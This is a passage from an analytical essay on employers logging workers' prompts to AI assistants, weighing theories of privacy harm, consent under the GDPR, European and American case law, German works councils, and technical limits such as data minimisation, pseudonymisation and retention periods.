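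Comparing what the records contain and who controls them is more useful than relying on a definition, which can't show whether workers are worse off. The table applies the four-part typology to three kinds of record and describes common arrangements, most of which an employer could change.

| | Usage counts | Prompt text | Speech transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Managing licences, sometimes appraisal | Security and legal evidence | Minutes, or appraisal in call centres |
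| Invasiveness: content | How often she uses the assistant | Her questions, drafts and mistakes | What she and everyone else said |
| Invasiveness: her control | She can use the assistant more or less | She can leave a question untyped | Little, once recording starts |
| Synchronicity | Regular reports | Instant scanning, but people usually look later | Live scoring, or a search months later |
| Transparency | She may not know that anyone can see her figures by name | Her screen does not show who can read them | Notice depends on the product and its settings |

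Usage counts are at the mild end of the invasiveness scale. Prompt text is harder to place because one log can cover the whole scale. Ravid and colleagues treat a person's thoughts and feelings as the most invasive target of monitoring, and give the content of personal emails as an example. In one afternoon an agent might ask about the night tariff, abandon a half-written apology to a customer, ask whether typing could be making her wrist tingle, and get help wording a grievance about her supervisor. Only the tariff question is clearly a record of task performance.

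Sam Illingworth's AI newsletter article *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (2026) makes a similar point. It lists holiday plans, health questions, applications for other jobs and complaints about a manager among the things people type into these tools. The system stores these alongside work questions, so anyone who searches the log broadly may find both. The personal entries put the log as a whole near the invasive end, even if nine in ten prompts are about tariffs.

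A transcript of a team meeting usually contains fewer secrets because people choose their words for the colleagues in the room, but they have less control over the record.

### Whether the older findings apply

The second premise combines claims about stress, trust and openness, which have different amounts of support. The average link between monitoring and stress is small, and much of the research on trust is based on people's responses to imagined workplaces. The evidence on openness is better. In Almog's study, freelancers followed less of an AI's good advice when an evaluator could see how often they followed its advice, and their work suffered.

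None of these studies compared people whose managers could read their prompts with people whose managers could not. Older research is little help, since Ravid and colleagues found few studies of monitoring aimed at thoughts, feelings or physiology. Logging prompts may therefore be more stressful than the averages suggest, because prompts reveal more than a keystroke count, or less stressful, because the worker gets help in return.

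The premise is easier to defend if it is narrowed to the claim that some workers hold back from using an assistant when someone who evaluates them can see how they use it. That is enough to worry an employer, but it does not show that logging makes people ill or destroys their trust.

### Whether workers can avoid it

An agent who doesn't want a question logged can keep it to herself, ask a colleague or use her own phone. If the company merely allows the assistant, she can ignore it, but if the company sets her daily call target on the assumption that she uses it, she falls behind whenever she avoids it.

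The philosopher Evan Arnet argues in *Employee Monitoring and Your New AI Supervisor* (2026) that workers who stay in a monitored job have not necessarily agreed to the monitoring, even tacitly. Those who dislike it may have nowhere better to go because of a slow labour market, a lack of local jobs or monitoring across their whole industry. Monitoring this widespread is especially likely with AI assistants, because a product such as Copilot saves its conversations wherever the worker uses it. Arnet adds that almost any practice would be acceptable if the freedom to find another job were enough to justify it.

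The third premise is therefore true of many workers but not all. It also has more to do with blame than with harm. A worker who could easily do without the assistant may still feel uneasy about the log, but it is harder to hold her employer responsible for that.

### The missing step

Suppose the company secretly logs one agent's prompts and never looks at them. It switches off a second agent's log but falsely tells her that her supervisor reads her prompts. The second agent may hold back questions and sleep badly, while the first carries on as before.

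Stress, distrust and silence depend on whether workers believe they are being monitored, and the log matters only because it makes that belief reasonable. In an experiment cited by the legal scholar Ryan Calo, customers buying embarrassing products felt more uncomfortable when a dummy camera pointed at the till, even though it recorded nothing.

The psychological evidence suggests that workers who expect someone to read their prompts may suffer even if no one does. But this doesn't mean that an unread log harms someone who doesn't know about it or is confident that nobody will open it. To show that the log is harmful in itself, critics need an account of harm that doesn't depend on stress or changed behaviour.

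### Accounts of privacy harm

Calo (2011), in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, divides privacy harms into two kinds. A subjective harm is the perception of unwanted observation and the anxiety or embarrassment that comes with it. An objective harm is the use of information about a person against her when she did not expect that use or had no real choice about it. He compares the first to assault, which in law is the fear of a blow, and the second to battery, which is the blow itself. An agent suffers a subjective harm if she worries that her supervisor will read her tariff question, and an objective one if he quotes it to mark her down.

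Calo suggests judging a subjective harm by how much a person dislikes the observation and how extensive it is. To use illustrative numbers, people's dislike of being seen in the street may be only two out of ten, but cameras that cover every street and store the footage could still do a harm of eight out of ten. In the same way, someone might not mind the logging of one question but object to a log of every question she asked in a year.

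The judge Richard Posner took a narrower view. According to Calo, Posner thought that a computer doesn't harm anyone's privacy by collecting or processing information, because the harm begins when a person gets hold of the information and misuses it. Calo replies with a story in which police software scans a psychologist's notes and sends a ticket to every patient who mentioned smoking marijuana. No officer reads the notes, but the patients are plainly worse off. An employer could similarly have software score prompts and adjust bonuses, so an assurance that nobody reads the log is weaker than an assurance that nobody uses it.

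But Calo's account does not support the claim that an unused log harms a worker who knows nothing about it. He compares the risk of such a harm to the risk of getting burned, which is not yet an injury. He even accepts that a Peeping Tom does not harm his victim's privacy until she finds out or he uses what he saw. Awkwardly, this implies that a company that hides its log would cause less subjective harm than one that admits to it. Letters that tell customers about a data breach raise the same difficulty, because they cause anxiety the customers would otherwise have escaped. Calo still supports them because rules can reasonably aim to make later harm less likely.

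The law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove have a broader list. Citron and Solove (2022), in *Privacy Harms*, treat harm as a setback to someone's interests, which leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Four of their categories could apply to logs:

- **Chilling effects:** fear of observation deters people from speaking or exploring ideas.
- **Thwarted expectations:** an organisation breaks its word about what it will do with data.
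- **Relationship harms:** a breach of confidence damages the trust between people, or between people and an organisation.
- **Lack of control:** people cannot limit what an organisation keeps or does with their data, so they cannot manage the risk.

Lack of control comes closest to making storage itself a harm, but American federal courts have often rejected this idea. In *Braitberg v. Charter Communications* and *Gubala v. Time Warner Cable*, customers sued cable companies for keeping personal data that the law required them to delete. In *Rivera v. Google*, people sued Google for storing their biometric data without their consent. In each case, the court held that the plaintiffs could not sue in federal court because merely keeping the data had not harmed them. But the Illinois Supreme Court has allowed people to sue under the state's biometric privacy law without showing any further injury.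 Citron and Solove think the federal courts take too narrow a view of harm and ignore small injuries that add up across millions of people.

The Supreme Court has also been wary of chilling effects. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a case about government surveillance, it held that a "subjective 'chill'" could not substitute for a specific objective harm or the threat of one. Almog's results are evidence that such effects are not purely subjective, since he could count the good advice that workers refused. But a single agent would still struggle to prove which questions she would have asked without logging.

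In these storage cases, people accused a company of breaking a legal rule, so Citron and Solove's argument is most convincing when an employer breaks a promise, for example by keeping prompts for ten years after promising to delete them within thirty days. They note that contract law sometimes protects a preference with little market value. In one building case, unfinished work lowered a property's value by $3,000, but the court awarded $90,000. An employer that keeps prompts only as long as it said it would has not broken a promise, although workers may still dislike this.

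### When information leaves its setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum focuses more on where information goes than on who holds it. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that gathering and sharing information should follow the norms of the setting. For example, a patient expects her doctor to know about her illness but not to tell her employer.

Diamantis explains how to apply the theory in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*. An analyst describes a flow of information by its sender, recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the norms that govern its transfer. For a new technology, the analyst finds a familiar setting that resembles it and asks whether the flow would break that setting's norms. If it would, the flow is suspect but may still be acceptable if it serves the setting's purposes or wider moral values.

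When an agent asks the assistant about the night tariff, she reveals a gap in her knowledge. If her supervisor later reads the question, that information reaches someone she didn't send it to. This looks like a breach if asking the assistant is like asking a librarian or a trusted colleague, but not if it is like making a note in a customer's file, which it is normal for a supervisor to read.

Diamantis criticises the theory for leaving this kind of choice open. He argues that in court, a company with more money and experience would usually be better at persuading a judge to accept the comparison that suits it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to turn the theory into law, but it does not refute Nissenbaum's point that people can share something in one setting without sharing it everywhere. Her theory is about the movement of information, so it offers more reason to object when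 a supervisor reads a prompt than when a copy sits unopened in storage.

### The power to look

The claim that an unread log is harmful fits best with republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party. Republicans think a person is unfree when someone has unchecked power over her, even if he is kind and never uses it. *A republican account of the value of privacy* (Roberts, 2015) extends this to someone who doesn't know she has lost privacy and suffers no interference afterwards.

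A thought experiment from Calo seems to count against this view. An inventor builds a telescope powerful enough to watch creatures on a distant planet, whom she can never affect. Calo is not troubled by this. A republican could agree, because the inventor has no power over the creatures, whereas an employer can discipline or dismiss the people whose prompts it stores.

Lazar (2021), in *Micro-domination*, gives three conditions for domination:

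1. Leaving the relationship would be costly for the weaker party.
2. The stronger party can interfere in choices that the weaker party would otherwise make.
3. The weaker party has no control, direct or indirect, over how the stronger party uses that power.

An agent who would struggle to find another job and has no say in who opens her log meets the first and last of these conditions. Interference is less clear, because reading her questions doesn't stop her from doing anything. But the log can help a hostile manager find grounds for using the power he already has. Illingworth describes a case at a contact centre in Dundee run by the telecoms company BT. After one report of misuse, BT reviewed three months of Teams messages and dismissed two people for gross misconduct, saying their words could be seen as inciting violence against a colleague. The judge found that the managers "had approached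 matters with a completely closed mind", and both workers won claims for unfair dismissal, with awards of £26,396 and £31,553.

Lazar worries mainly about small powers that add up to something serious. A factory manager who gives a worker the most repetitive task for a week does her no lasting damage, but a career of such weeks can injure her. Complaints procedures are bad at catching this, because no single week seems worth a complaint. The same could be true of logged prompts, since few people would file a grievance over one stored question about a tariff.

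The republican argument applies too broadly, because emails, personnel files and a supervisor's memory also give an employer material to use against someone. If the law lets the company dismiss an agent without giving a reason, deleting her prompts barely reduces its power over her. If she never learns of the log and nobody ever uses it, her life goes exactly as it would have without it. She may be less free in the republican sense, but it is hard to say what harm she has suffered. The argument is more convincing as a case for checks on who may open the log than as proof that keeping it is harmful.

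### The case that logging is benign

A defender of logging can argue that the employer pays for the assistant, the account and the agent's time, so it is reasonable for the employer to record what she does with them. Arnet answers that workers often can't do their jobs without the employer's equipment, and that property rights have limits, since a homeowner may not booby-trap his house. Ownership is still a fair response to some complaints. The agent didn't have to ask the company's assistant about her wrist, and if she has a phone she could have asked elsewhere. The argument is weaker for her questions about tariffs, which she needs to ask to do her work.

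An employer must also be able to trace leaks and give evidence to courts, which requires some records. Posner thought that professional detachment could reduce the harm when someone looks at them, as it does when a doctor examines a patient. This supports letting a trained investigator search the log after a leak, but not letting a supervisor browse it to see which of his staff are slow.

Critics of monitoring usually underrate the objection that its average effects are small. If monitoring were generally devastating, decades of research should have found more than a slight rise in stress. Averages can hide bad workplaces, and Citron and Solove are right that small harms add up. But a harm spread across a million people can still be small for each of them, and employers and customers may gain from the records. The averages give critics little reason to call every log a serious injury, though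 they can't show that prompt logs are safe, because the underlying studies didn't include prompt logs.

Logs can also protect workers, for example by clearing an agent accused of quoting the wrong price. However, the employer usually controls searches of the logs, so the agent benefits only if she can get the whole conversation. Evidence about AI use can also count against a worker. Illingworth describes a native Greek speaker who brought a sexual harassment claim in London without a lawyer and used ChatGPT to write her witness statement. The other side objected to her use of ChatGPT. No employer's log was involved, but a log would make such evidence easier to find.

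Finally, an unread record may well change nothing if workers have good reason to believe that nobody will look, as when months pass and no one mentions the log. This is much less likely where a manager can open the log at any time, because workers who expect the manager to read it can change what they ask the assistant before anyone does. An employer that relies on this argument therefore has to convince workers that it will not read the log, which is harder than leaving the log unread.

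### Collection, access, appraisal and reuse

Logging can harm workers when the employer collects their prompts, when someone gains access to those prompts, when a manager uses them in an appraisal, or when the employer reuses them for another purpose. The evidence for these harms is very uneven.

The evidence of harm is weakest for collection alone. No study has isolated the effect of storing prompts that workers know nobody will read. In a Chinese phone factory, output rose when curtains hid workers from view, even though computers still counted every unit. The case against collection alone therefore rests on arguments about control and domination rather than on measured effects.

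There is more evidence about the effect of access, which depends on who has it. In the FAU study, people objected more to a monitoring system when managers could see the data. Meta's employees had good reason to be angry when colleagues across the company could open their recordings, regardless of what their managers did.

The evidence is strongest for the expectation of appraisal. The best evidence comes from Almog's randomised Upwork experiment, and Schlund and Zitek's comparison of monitoring for evaluation with monitoring for development supports the same conclusion. But Illingworth wrote in September 2026 that no employer had yet been shown to have disciplined someone for what they typed into an enterprise AI tool. Such discipline may be rare, or workers may seldom find out what turned a manager against them.

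The evidence on reuse comes from individual cases, such as BT's search through old messages and Meta's attempt to turn its employees' activity into training data. These cases show that reuse happens and that people can lose their jobs afterward, but not how often either occurs. An employer cannot reuse a prompt it has deleted, so the risk of reuse is a good reason to limit what employers keep, even if an unread log has not yet harmed anyone.

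## Whether workers can consent to being logged

If the agent at the electricity company freely agrees to let the company keep her prompts, she has much less reason to object, because she decides what happens to her words. But an employer can get a signature from almost anyone who needs the job. Whether her signature shows that she freely agreed depends on what she knew when she signed and what would have happened if she had refused.

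### What valid consent needs

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. The European Data Protection Board brings together Europe's data protection regulators. According to its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), people must have a real choice, must not suffer for refusing and must be able to change their minds. These are sensible conditions for consent anywhere, although the Board was interpreting a particular law.

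Suppose a company tells a worker to start using an AI assistant that logs her activity and asks her to tick an "I agree" box. For her consent to be informed, she would need to know who can read her prompts, how long the company keeps them and what it may use them for. Her manager may not know all this, and the answers can change. For example, a worker who agreed to logging in September 2025 had not agreed to the individual prompt counts that Microsoft introduced for full Copilot licences a month later.

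The single box also covers uses she may feel differently about. She might be happy for software to check her prompts for customers' bank details but not for her supervisor to read the prompts. For her consent to be specific, the company would have to ask about each use separately.

The Board gives one example of free consent at work. A film crew plans to film in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Anyone who minds gets an equivalent desk elsewhere during filming. Similarly, an agent who objected to logging would need an equally good assistant that keeps no log, and the same targets and prospects. Few employers are likely to offer that, because a security log that leaves out everyone who objects is little use for tracing a leak.

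Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If a worker withdraws consent, the company can no longer rely on it, but what the company did with her prompts before then remains lawful. A supervisor who has already read her questions can't be made to forget them. She may also lose access to the assistant after months of getting used to it.

A worker's consent also covers only herself. If she asks the assistant how to deal with a colleague who drinks at work, the log contains information about that colleague, who has not been asked for consent.

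### When the employer requires or rewards AI use

If the assistant is compulsory and always logged, the agent can refuse logging only by refusing an instruction, so the tick box is a formality. Softer pressure can have much the same effect. Suppose the agent handles 40 calls a day without help, and the company raises everybody's target by 15% to match the gain that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found:

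40 × 1.15 = 46

If she refuses to be logged, she has no assistant and falls six calls short every day, although nobody has punished her for refusing. A bonus for using AI creates similar pressure, because she loses it if she refuses. The Board accepts employees' consent only where there are "no adverse consequences at all" whichever way they answer.

Even a voluntary scheme can put pressure on people if managers use the logs to judge them. Imagine that ten agents may choose whether to show their logs to a supervisor before their appraisals. The logs deserve scores from 1 to 10, each agent knows her own score, and the supervisor assumes that any log he hasn't seen is average for those still hidden. If nobody shares, he assumes a score of 5.5, so the five agents who would score 6 to 10 gain by sharing. The average of the hidden logs then falls to

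(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ÷ 5 = 3

Now the agents with scores of 4 and 5 gain by sharing their logs. The average score among the remaining agents falls to 2, so the agent with a 3 shares too. The average then falls to 1.5, so the agent with a 2 also shares. Only the agent with the worst log keeps it private, and the supervisor can guess that it is poor.

Economists call this process unravelling. Real supervisors are less calculating, and many would accept that a good worker might have a private reason to refuse. But an agent who refuses because she wants to hide a question about her health can't easily prove it.

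### Legitimate interests instead of consent

European regulators have doubted for years that employees can consent freely. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board, wrote that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent". It advised employers to find another legal basis for most of the data they process about staff. It also said that leaving a default setting unchanged does not generally count as consent, so a worker who never opens the assistant's settings has not agreed to them. The Board repeated the main advice in 2020.

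Employers therefore usually rely on "legitimate interests", another of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing personal data. An employer must have a legitimate purpose and must need the data for that purpose. It must then weigh its interests against those of the people the data concern, and may process the data only if their interests do not override its own.

Examining the same prompts can pass or fail this test, depending on the purpose. An automatic check for bank details protects customers, and the company probably couldn't do it without examining what agents type. A supervisor who wants to find out whether an agent understands the tariffs could listen to some of her calls or ask her. Reading her logged questions for that purpose would probably fail the test because he doesn't need them.

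The Working Party considered a similar problem with equipment that decrypts all of a company's internet traffic to look for threats. It accepted that protecting the network was a legitimate interest but thought that monitoring everything staff did online was disproportionate. It suggested giving them an unmonitored connection or terminal for private use. This would help the agent who wants to ask about her tingling wrist, but not the agent who is embarrassed to ask about tariffs, because her question is part of her job.

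The wrist question raises another legal problem because the GDPR gives special protection to data about health, trade union membership, religion and some other subjects. An employer with a legitimate interest in processing such data must also meet one of a list of exceptions. Explicit consent is one, but employees can rarely give it freely. A company that logs everything will almost certainly collect some of this data without knowing in advance which prompts contain it.

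Legitimate interests is a more honest basis than a forced signature because the employer has to justify the logging rather than rely on a signed form. Its main weakness is that the employer decides whether its own interests outweigh the workers'. Workers can object and can complain to a regulator, but usually only after the employer has decided in its own favour. The Working Party noticed that IT staff often write monitoring policies mainly with security in mind, and it recommended that a representative sample of employees help judge whether the monitoring is necessary.

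### The Bărbulescu judgment

The best-known European ruling on employers reading workers' messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court, which is not part of the European Union, decides whether states have respected the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and correspondence.

Mr Bărbulescu worked for a private company that had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for nine days, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and later dismissed him. He knew about the ban but may not have known about the recording. The Romanian government said he had signed a notice about monitoring sometime between 3 and 13 July, but the recording began on 5 July.

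The Romanian courts upheld his dismissal, and at first the European Court found no violation. In 2017 its Grand Chamber disagreed by eleven votes to six (European Court of Human Rights, 2017). The majority held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". They faulted the Romanian courts for not checking whether the company had given proper notice, had good reasons and could have done something less intrusive, but they did not forbid employers to read messages.

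The European Court of Human Rights' question-and-answer guide, *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), lists six things that national courts should examine. The right-hand column applies them to prompt logs, which the Court did not consider.

| What courts should examine | The electricity company's prompt log |
|---|---|
| Whether the employer gave clear notice in advance | "We may monitor company systems" is probably too vague. The agent should know beforehand that somebody may read her words. |
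| How far the monitoring went | Counting prompts intrudes less than reading them. A search for one customer's name intrudes less than a year of questions, and two readers less than twenty. |
| Whether the employer had legitimate reasons | Reading the text needs a weightier reason than counting. A suspected leak might be enough, but curiosity about who is struggling probably would not. |
| Whether a less intrusive method would have worked | The company can find unused licences from usage data, and a supervisor can judge an agent's work from her calls. |
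| What happened to the worker, and whether the employer kept to its stated aim | Dismissal is the most serious outcome. It would count against the company if it had kept the log for security and used it for appraisal. |
| Whether there were adequate safeguards | Nobody should be able to open the text unless the agent has had notice that this could happen. |

The Court added that workers must be able to take their complaint to a judge.

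The judgment may not cover everything an agent types. Mr Bărbulescu was writing to people, and a question to software may not count as correspondence. But the Court also protects information gathered by monitoring a person's internet use, and it accepts that private life can include professional activities. A judge would probably treat the agent's question about her wrist as part of her private life, but it is less clear how a judge would treat her question about the night tariff.

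Usage data may be protected too, even when it doesn't include the content of communications. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025), an employer asked a phone company for 13 months of roaming records from an employee's work mobile, to check whether he had been abroad when the attendance register showed him at work. The records listed times, countries, phone numbers and call lengths, but not what anyone said. The Ukrainian courts held that these were not his personal data. The European Court disagreed, and found a violation because the Ukrainian courts had not fully assessed the Bărbulescu factors.

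The European Trade Union Confederation told the Court that employers should have to get workers' consent, or at least notify them, before processing their data. The Court made notice essential but did not include consent among its six factors. This is consistent with the regulators' doubts, but it means that an employer with good reasons and proper safeguards can read messages over a worker's objection.

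The judgment binds states rather than employers, and Mr Bărbulescu won it ten years after his dismissal. The Court rejected his claim for financial loss and decided that its finding of a violation was sufficient redress for any non-financial harm.

### Agreement through a works council

Workers have little power to refuse logging individually, but may have more if they negotiate together. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them, and the employer then needs the council's agreement to introduce technical devices for monitoring workers' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this rule to devices capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use them that way. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides, so the council can force a negotiation but doesn't have an absolute veto.

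A prompt log that identifies each user seems to fit this rule well. In January 2024, however, the Hamburg Labour Court held that a works council had no such right over ChatGPT. *Germany*, by the lawyers Schulke and Papke, describes the case. The employer had published guidelines that allowed staff to use ChatGPT through a web browser, but they had to open private accounts and pay any costs themselves. The group's works council asked the court for an urgent order to block ChatGPT, and the court refused.

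It was crucial that the employer had not installed ChatGPT or supplied accounts, and could not look inside private ones. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) summarises the ruling as finding no monitoring as long as the employer did not know who was using ChatGPT, when, how or how much. The browser's records might have shown who visited the site, but the company and the council already had an agreement on browsers. The council also argued that the guidelines needed its agreement because they regulated employees' conduct, but the court thought they only concerned how people did their work.

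With Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise, the employer supplies the account and has access to its records, so they differ from the private accounts in the Hamburg case on every point that mattered. Schulke and Papke expect courts to assess company accounts differently, and the Hamburg reasoning seems unlikely to cover them. The Hamburg decision came from a lower court in urgent proceedings, so other courts may not follow it even for private accounts.

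The ruling could give employers an incentive to tell staff to use their own accounts, since a company can then avoid negotiating over an assistant. The agent's supervisor cannot see the questions she asks through her own account, but she may have to pay for the tool, and any customer data she types goes to a service with which her employer has no contract.

A German employer must tell its works council about planned uses of AI and give it a chance to discuss them, even when the employer doesn't need the council's agreement. Since 2021, the council has also been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI, which few individual workers could afford to do.

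### Limits on what a works council can agree to

A works council cannot sign away its members' data protection rights. *MK v K GmbH* (2024), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a German company that was testing Workday, a cloud-based personnel system. The company's agreement with its works council listed the details it could transfer, such as names, work telephone numbers and start dates. The council's chair complained that the company had also sent his salary details, tax number, marital status and private contact details to its parent company's server in the United States.

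The Court of Justice held that a works agreement must satisfy the GDPR's general rules, including the requirement that the data be necessary for the purpose, and that judges may fully review whether it does. The Court accepted that the parties to such an agreement usually know their workplace well, but warned them against compromising for economic or practical reasons in ways that would undermine employees' protection. A works council therefore could not validly give managers access to every prompt in return for a pay rise if the managers had no need to read them.

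The case then went back to the German Federal Labour Court. According to its headnotes in Betriebs-Berater (2025), an employer that has agreed on a complete list of data cannot normally claim that it needed to transfer more. So if the electricity company and its works council list exactly what supervisors may see, the company will struggle to justify showing them anything else.

The chair asked for €3,000 for losing control of his data and won €200, according to heise online's *Too much data in the cloud*. The award matters in principle because American federal courts have often refused to treat such a loss as an injury, but €200 is a weak deterrent. Under the Bundesarbeitsgericht's order in *8 AZR 209/21*, he also had to pay fourteen fifteenths of the costs of the appeals.

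### Notice in the United States

American law relies much more on notifying workers than on getting their consent. The federal wiretap law restricts the interception of calls, emails and other electronic communications, but interception is generally lawful if one party consents. *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring*, by Adem, Mitchell and Pontious, explains that other exceptions let employers monitor communications on their own systems and in the ordinary course of business. The wiretap law also fits prompt logs poorly because it mainly covers messages in transit, while a manager who opens last month's prompts is reading a stored record on a system the company pays for.

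Employers often obtain consent through a policy that workers sign on their first day or click past when they log in. Courts do not accept every such policy. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), a woman used a company laptop to email her lawyer through a private account, and her employer read the messages. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to treat an unclear policy as consent, and it did not think the company's ownership of the laptop settled the matter. A worker who asks the company's AI assistant about a dispute with her employer would have a weaker case, because the company owns the account as well as the device.

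The Constitution gives government workers modest extra protection. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed a city to read text messages on pagers it had issued, because the search had a legitimate work purpose and was not excessive.

Some states require employers to tell workers that they are monitored. New York employers that monitor email, telephone or internet use must notify new employees in writing, get them to acknowledge the notice and post it where staff can see it. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. An acknowledgement shows only that the worker received the notice. These laws do not give workers a right to refuse the monitoring and keep their jobs.

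Suppliers leave consent to employers. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Enterprise make customers responsible for obtaining "all necessary consents" from users, according to ConductAtlas' *Enterprise Administrator Content Access and Logging*, an archived copy from July 2026. The clause does not specify which consents are necessary. An American company might rely on its signed computer policy. A German company might need an agreement with its works council but no individual consents. OpenAI does not have to find out in either case whether the worker had a real choice.

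### Individual opt-in, notice or collective consent

Advocates of a consent rule could ask for individual opt-in, under which an employer may log only workers who agree. Opt-in is attractive because logging affects workers differently. A worker with a chronic illness may have far more to lose from being logged than a colleague does, and neither a manager nor a works council can know that.

But a law that demands truly free consent would prohibit even a narrow security check that few employees mind, because most employees can't give such consent. If the law accepts a ticked box, nearly everyone will tick it and the employer can carry on as before. Employees may even be worse off for being asked, because the request can make monitoring look legitimate without giving them a choice, and the employer can now answer a complaint by producing their signatures. The European Data Protection Board guards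 against this by insisting that consent does not excuse collecting data the employer doesn't need.

Asking workers to opt in makes more sense when an employer can do without the data. A trainer could ask agents for examples of good prompts, let them choose which to share, and never tell their supervisors who declined.

A notice-only rule is cheaper, and employers don't have to pretend that workers have agreed. It would do some good, because many people who use AI at work know little about where their words go. With proper notice, the agent could at least ask about her wrist on her own phone instead. However, the employer would still be free to do whatever it has announced. Notice could also make people use the assistant less, as visibility did in Almog's experiments. An employer that has to announce unpopular monitoring may reconsider it, but only if it fears losing staff or customers.

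Collective consent deals best with the imbalance of power. A works council or union can refuse logging without exposing any one worker to a manager's resentment, and it can bargain over who may read the log and whether it counts in appraisals. Collective consent is also the only one of these rules that addresses Braverman's worry about managers taking over workers' knowledge. Under individual consent, an employer can learn the methods of a worker who refuses from a colleague who agrees to be logged.

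The objection to collective consent is that a majority may trade away what matters most to a few. Workers who never ask the assistant anything personal might accept full logging in return for better shifts, and that agreement would also bind a colleague with a chronic illness. The Court of Justice's ruling limits such agreements in the European Union, but someone has to sue to enforce those limits. A works council may also know less about the software than the company that bought it.

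The larger problem is that many workers have no body that can refuse on their behalf. Many German workplaces have no works council because nobody has organised an election, and only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. Freelancers such as those in Almog's experiment usually have nobody to negotiate for them. Collective consent is the best of the three rules where such a body exists. Elsewhere, workers' protection depends mainly on what the law lets an employer do without their agreement.

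## Limits on what may be collected, kept and used

Limits on data still give some protection to workers who can't refuse prompt logging, either individually or collectively. The GDPR sets two main limits. Data minimisation means that an employer may collect and keep only the personal data it needs for its stated purpose. Purpose limitation means that it may not reuse that data for an incompatible purpose. These rules bind employers in Europe, but a company anywhere could adopt them.

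Both rules are too general to settle what should happen to the agent's question about the night tariff. The electricity company still has to decide whether to store the question, whether to attach her name to it, who may search for it, when to delete it and what else to use it for.

### Collecting less

A company could let an AI assistant answer a worker's question without storing the question. To prevent leaks, software could check each prompt for customers' bank details as she sends it, block any prompt that contains them, and save only the time, her name and the type of data found. To find unused licences, the company needs to know only whether she used the assistant that month, not how many times.

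Not storing prompts is the most reliable limit, because nobody can search, leak or reuse a record that doesn't exist. It also leaves the employer with the least evidence. If the software misses an account number that an agent spelled out in words, the company can't find the prompt later. Nor can the agent prove that the assistant gave her the wrong price.

Regulators often ask whether a less intrusive record would serve the same purpose. Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025) describes an example from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, in which senior managers look at automatic webcam pictures to check that people at home have started work. The employer could instead check log-on times and let workers explain any discrepancy.

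Minimisation fails when the purpose is so broad that everything seems necessary. A company that keeps prompts for "security and service improvement" could justify keeping almost any prompt. If the purpose is "stopping staff from sending customers' bank details outside the company", somebody can test whether the prompts are needed for it.

### Keeping names apart from words

The company could store each prompt under a code, and someone who can't open the prompts could keep the list that matches codes to names. A trainer could then study common mistakes without learning who made them. But he couldn't quickly help an agent who was dangerously confused about what to tell a customer with a sparking meter.

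Replacing workers' names with codes does not make logs anonymous, because what workers type can identify them. An agent might mention that she is the only Polish speaker on the late shift, or type a customer's account number that anyone could match to the call records. European law still treats such records as personal data. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, took this view of large collections of health data in 2024, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2025). If an identifier links the entries about one person, the data are not anonymous, even when the organisation holding them doesn't know who that person is.

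Employers can also drop the words and the names and report only team averages, but these can expose a person too. Suppose a team of five averages 40 prompts each a week. One agent leaves, and the other four, who work exactly as before, average 45. The agent who left must have sent

5 × 40 - 4 × 45 = 200 - 180 = 20

A minimum group size, like the one in Microsoft's dashboard, is only a partial protection. With a minimum of five, the software withholds the second average because it covers only four people. But the software checks each average separately, and the leak comes from comparing two. If a team shrinks from 12 people to 11, both averages would pass even a minimum of ten.

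If managers can choose their own groups, they don't have to wait for somebody to leave. Suppose all 12 agents average 30 prompts this week, and the 11 who work full time average 31. The one part-timer sent

12 × 30 - 11 × 31 = 360 - 341 = 19

The manager doesn't have to assume that the others worked as usual, because both averages cover the same week. A minimum group size also gives no protection when everyone in the group did the same thing. If 50 people average zero prompts, the manager knows that none of them sent any.

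Better software would not show both averages when two groups differ by only a few people. It could also round the averages. If it rounds to the nearest ten, the manager in the first example sees 40 and 50, and can work out only that the agent who left sent fewer than 45 prompts. Rounding would also hide some changes from the employer, since a team whose average rose from 36 to 44 would seem not to have changed.

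### Restricting who may search

Workers object more to monitoring when their managers can see the data, so the company could keep the log from the worker's managers. A supervisor who needed information from it would send a written reason to an investigator in another department. A second person would approve the search, and the investigator would look only for the customer, file or dates in question. The supervisor would get an answer, such as "the assistant gave the wrong price", but not the conversation.

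Getting a second signature from another department takes time. If customer data is leaving the company on a Saturday night, the company won't want to wait, so it would need an emergency procedure that allows it to act without the signature and review the decision on Monday. A firm with eight employees may not have another department to sign.

Access rules often fail for ordinary reasons. Colleagues share a password, so nobody can tell who viewed the logs. An investigator searches a whole year of logs because it is easier than choosing dates, or tells the supervisor what else she found. The people who approve searches also work for the employer, and may find it hard to refuse a director.

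### Shortening retention

Deleting logged prompts after a short period limits how much a hostile manager can find, a thief can steal or the company can later reuse. A worker who sends 50 prompts a week produces about 2,600 in a year, but a log that deletes each prompt after 30 days never holds much more than 200 of them. Short retention gives little protection against a manager who reads the log every week.

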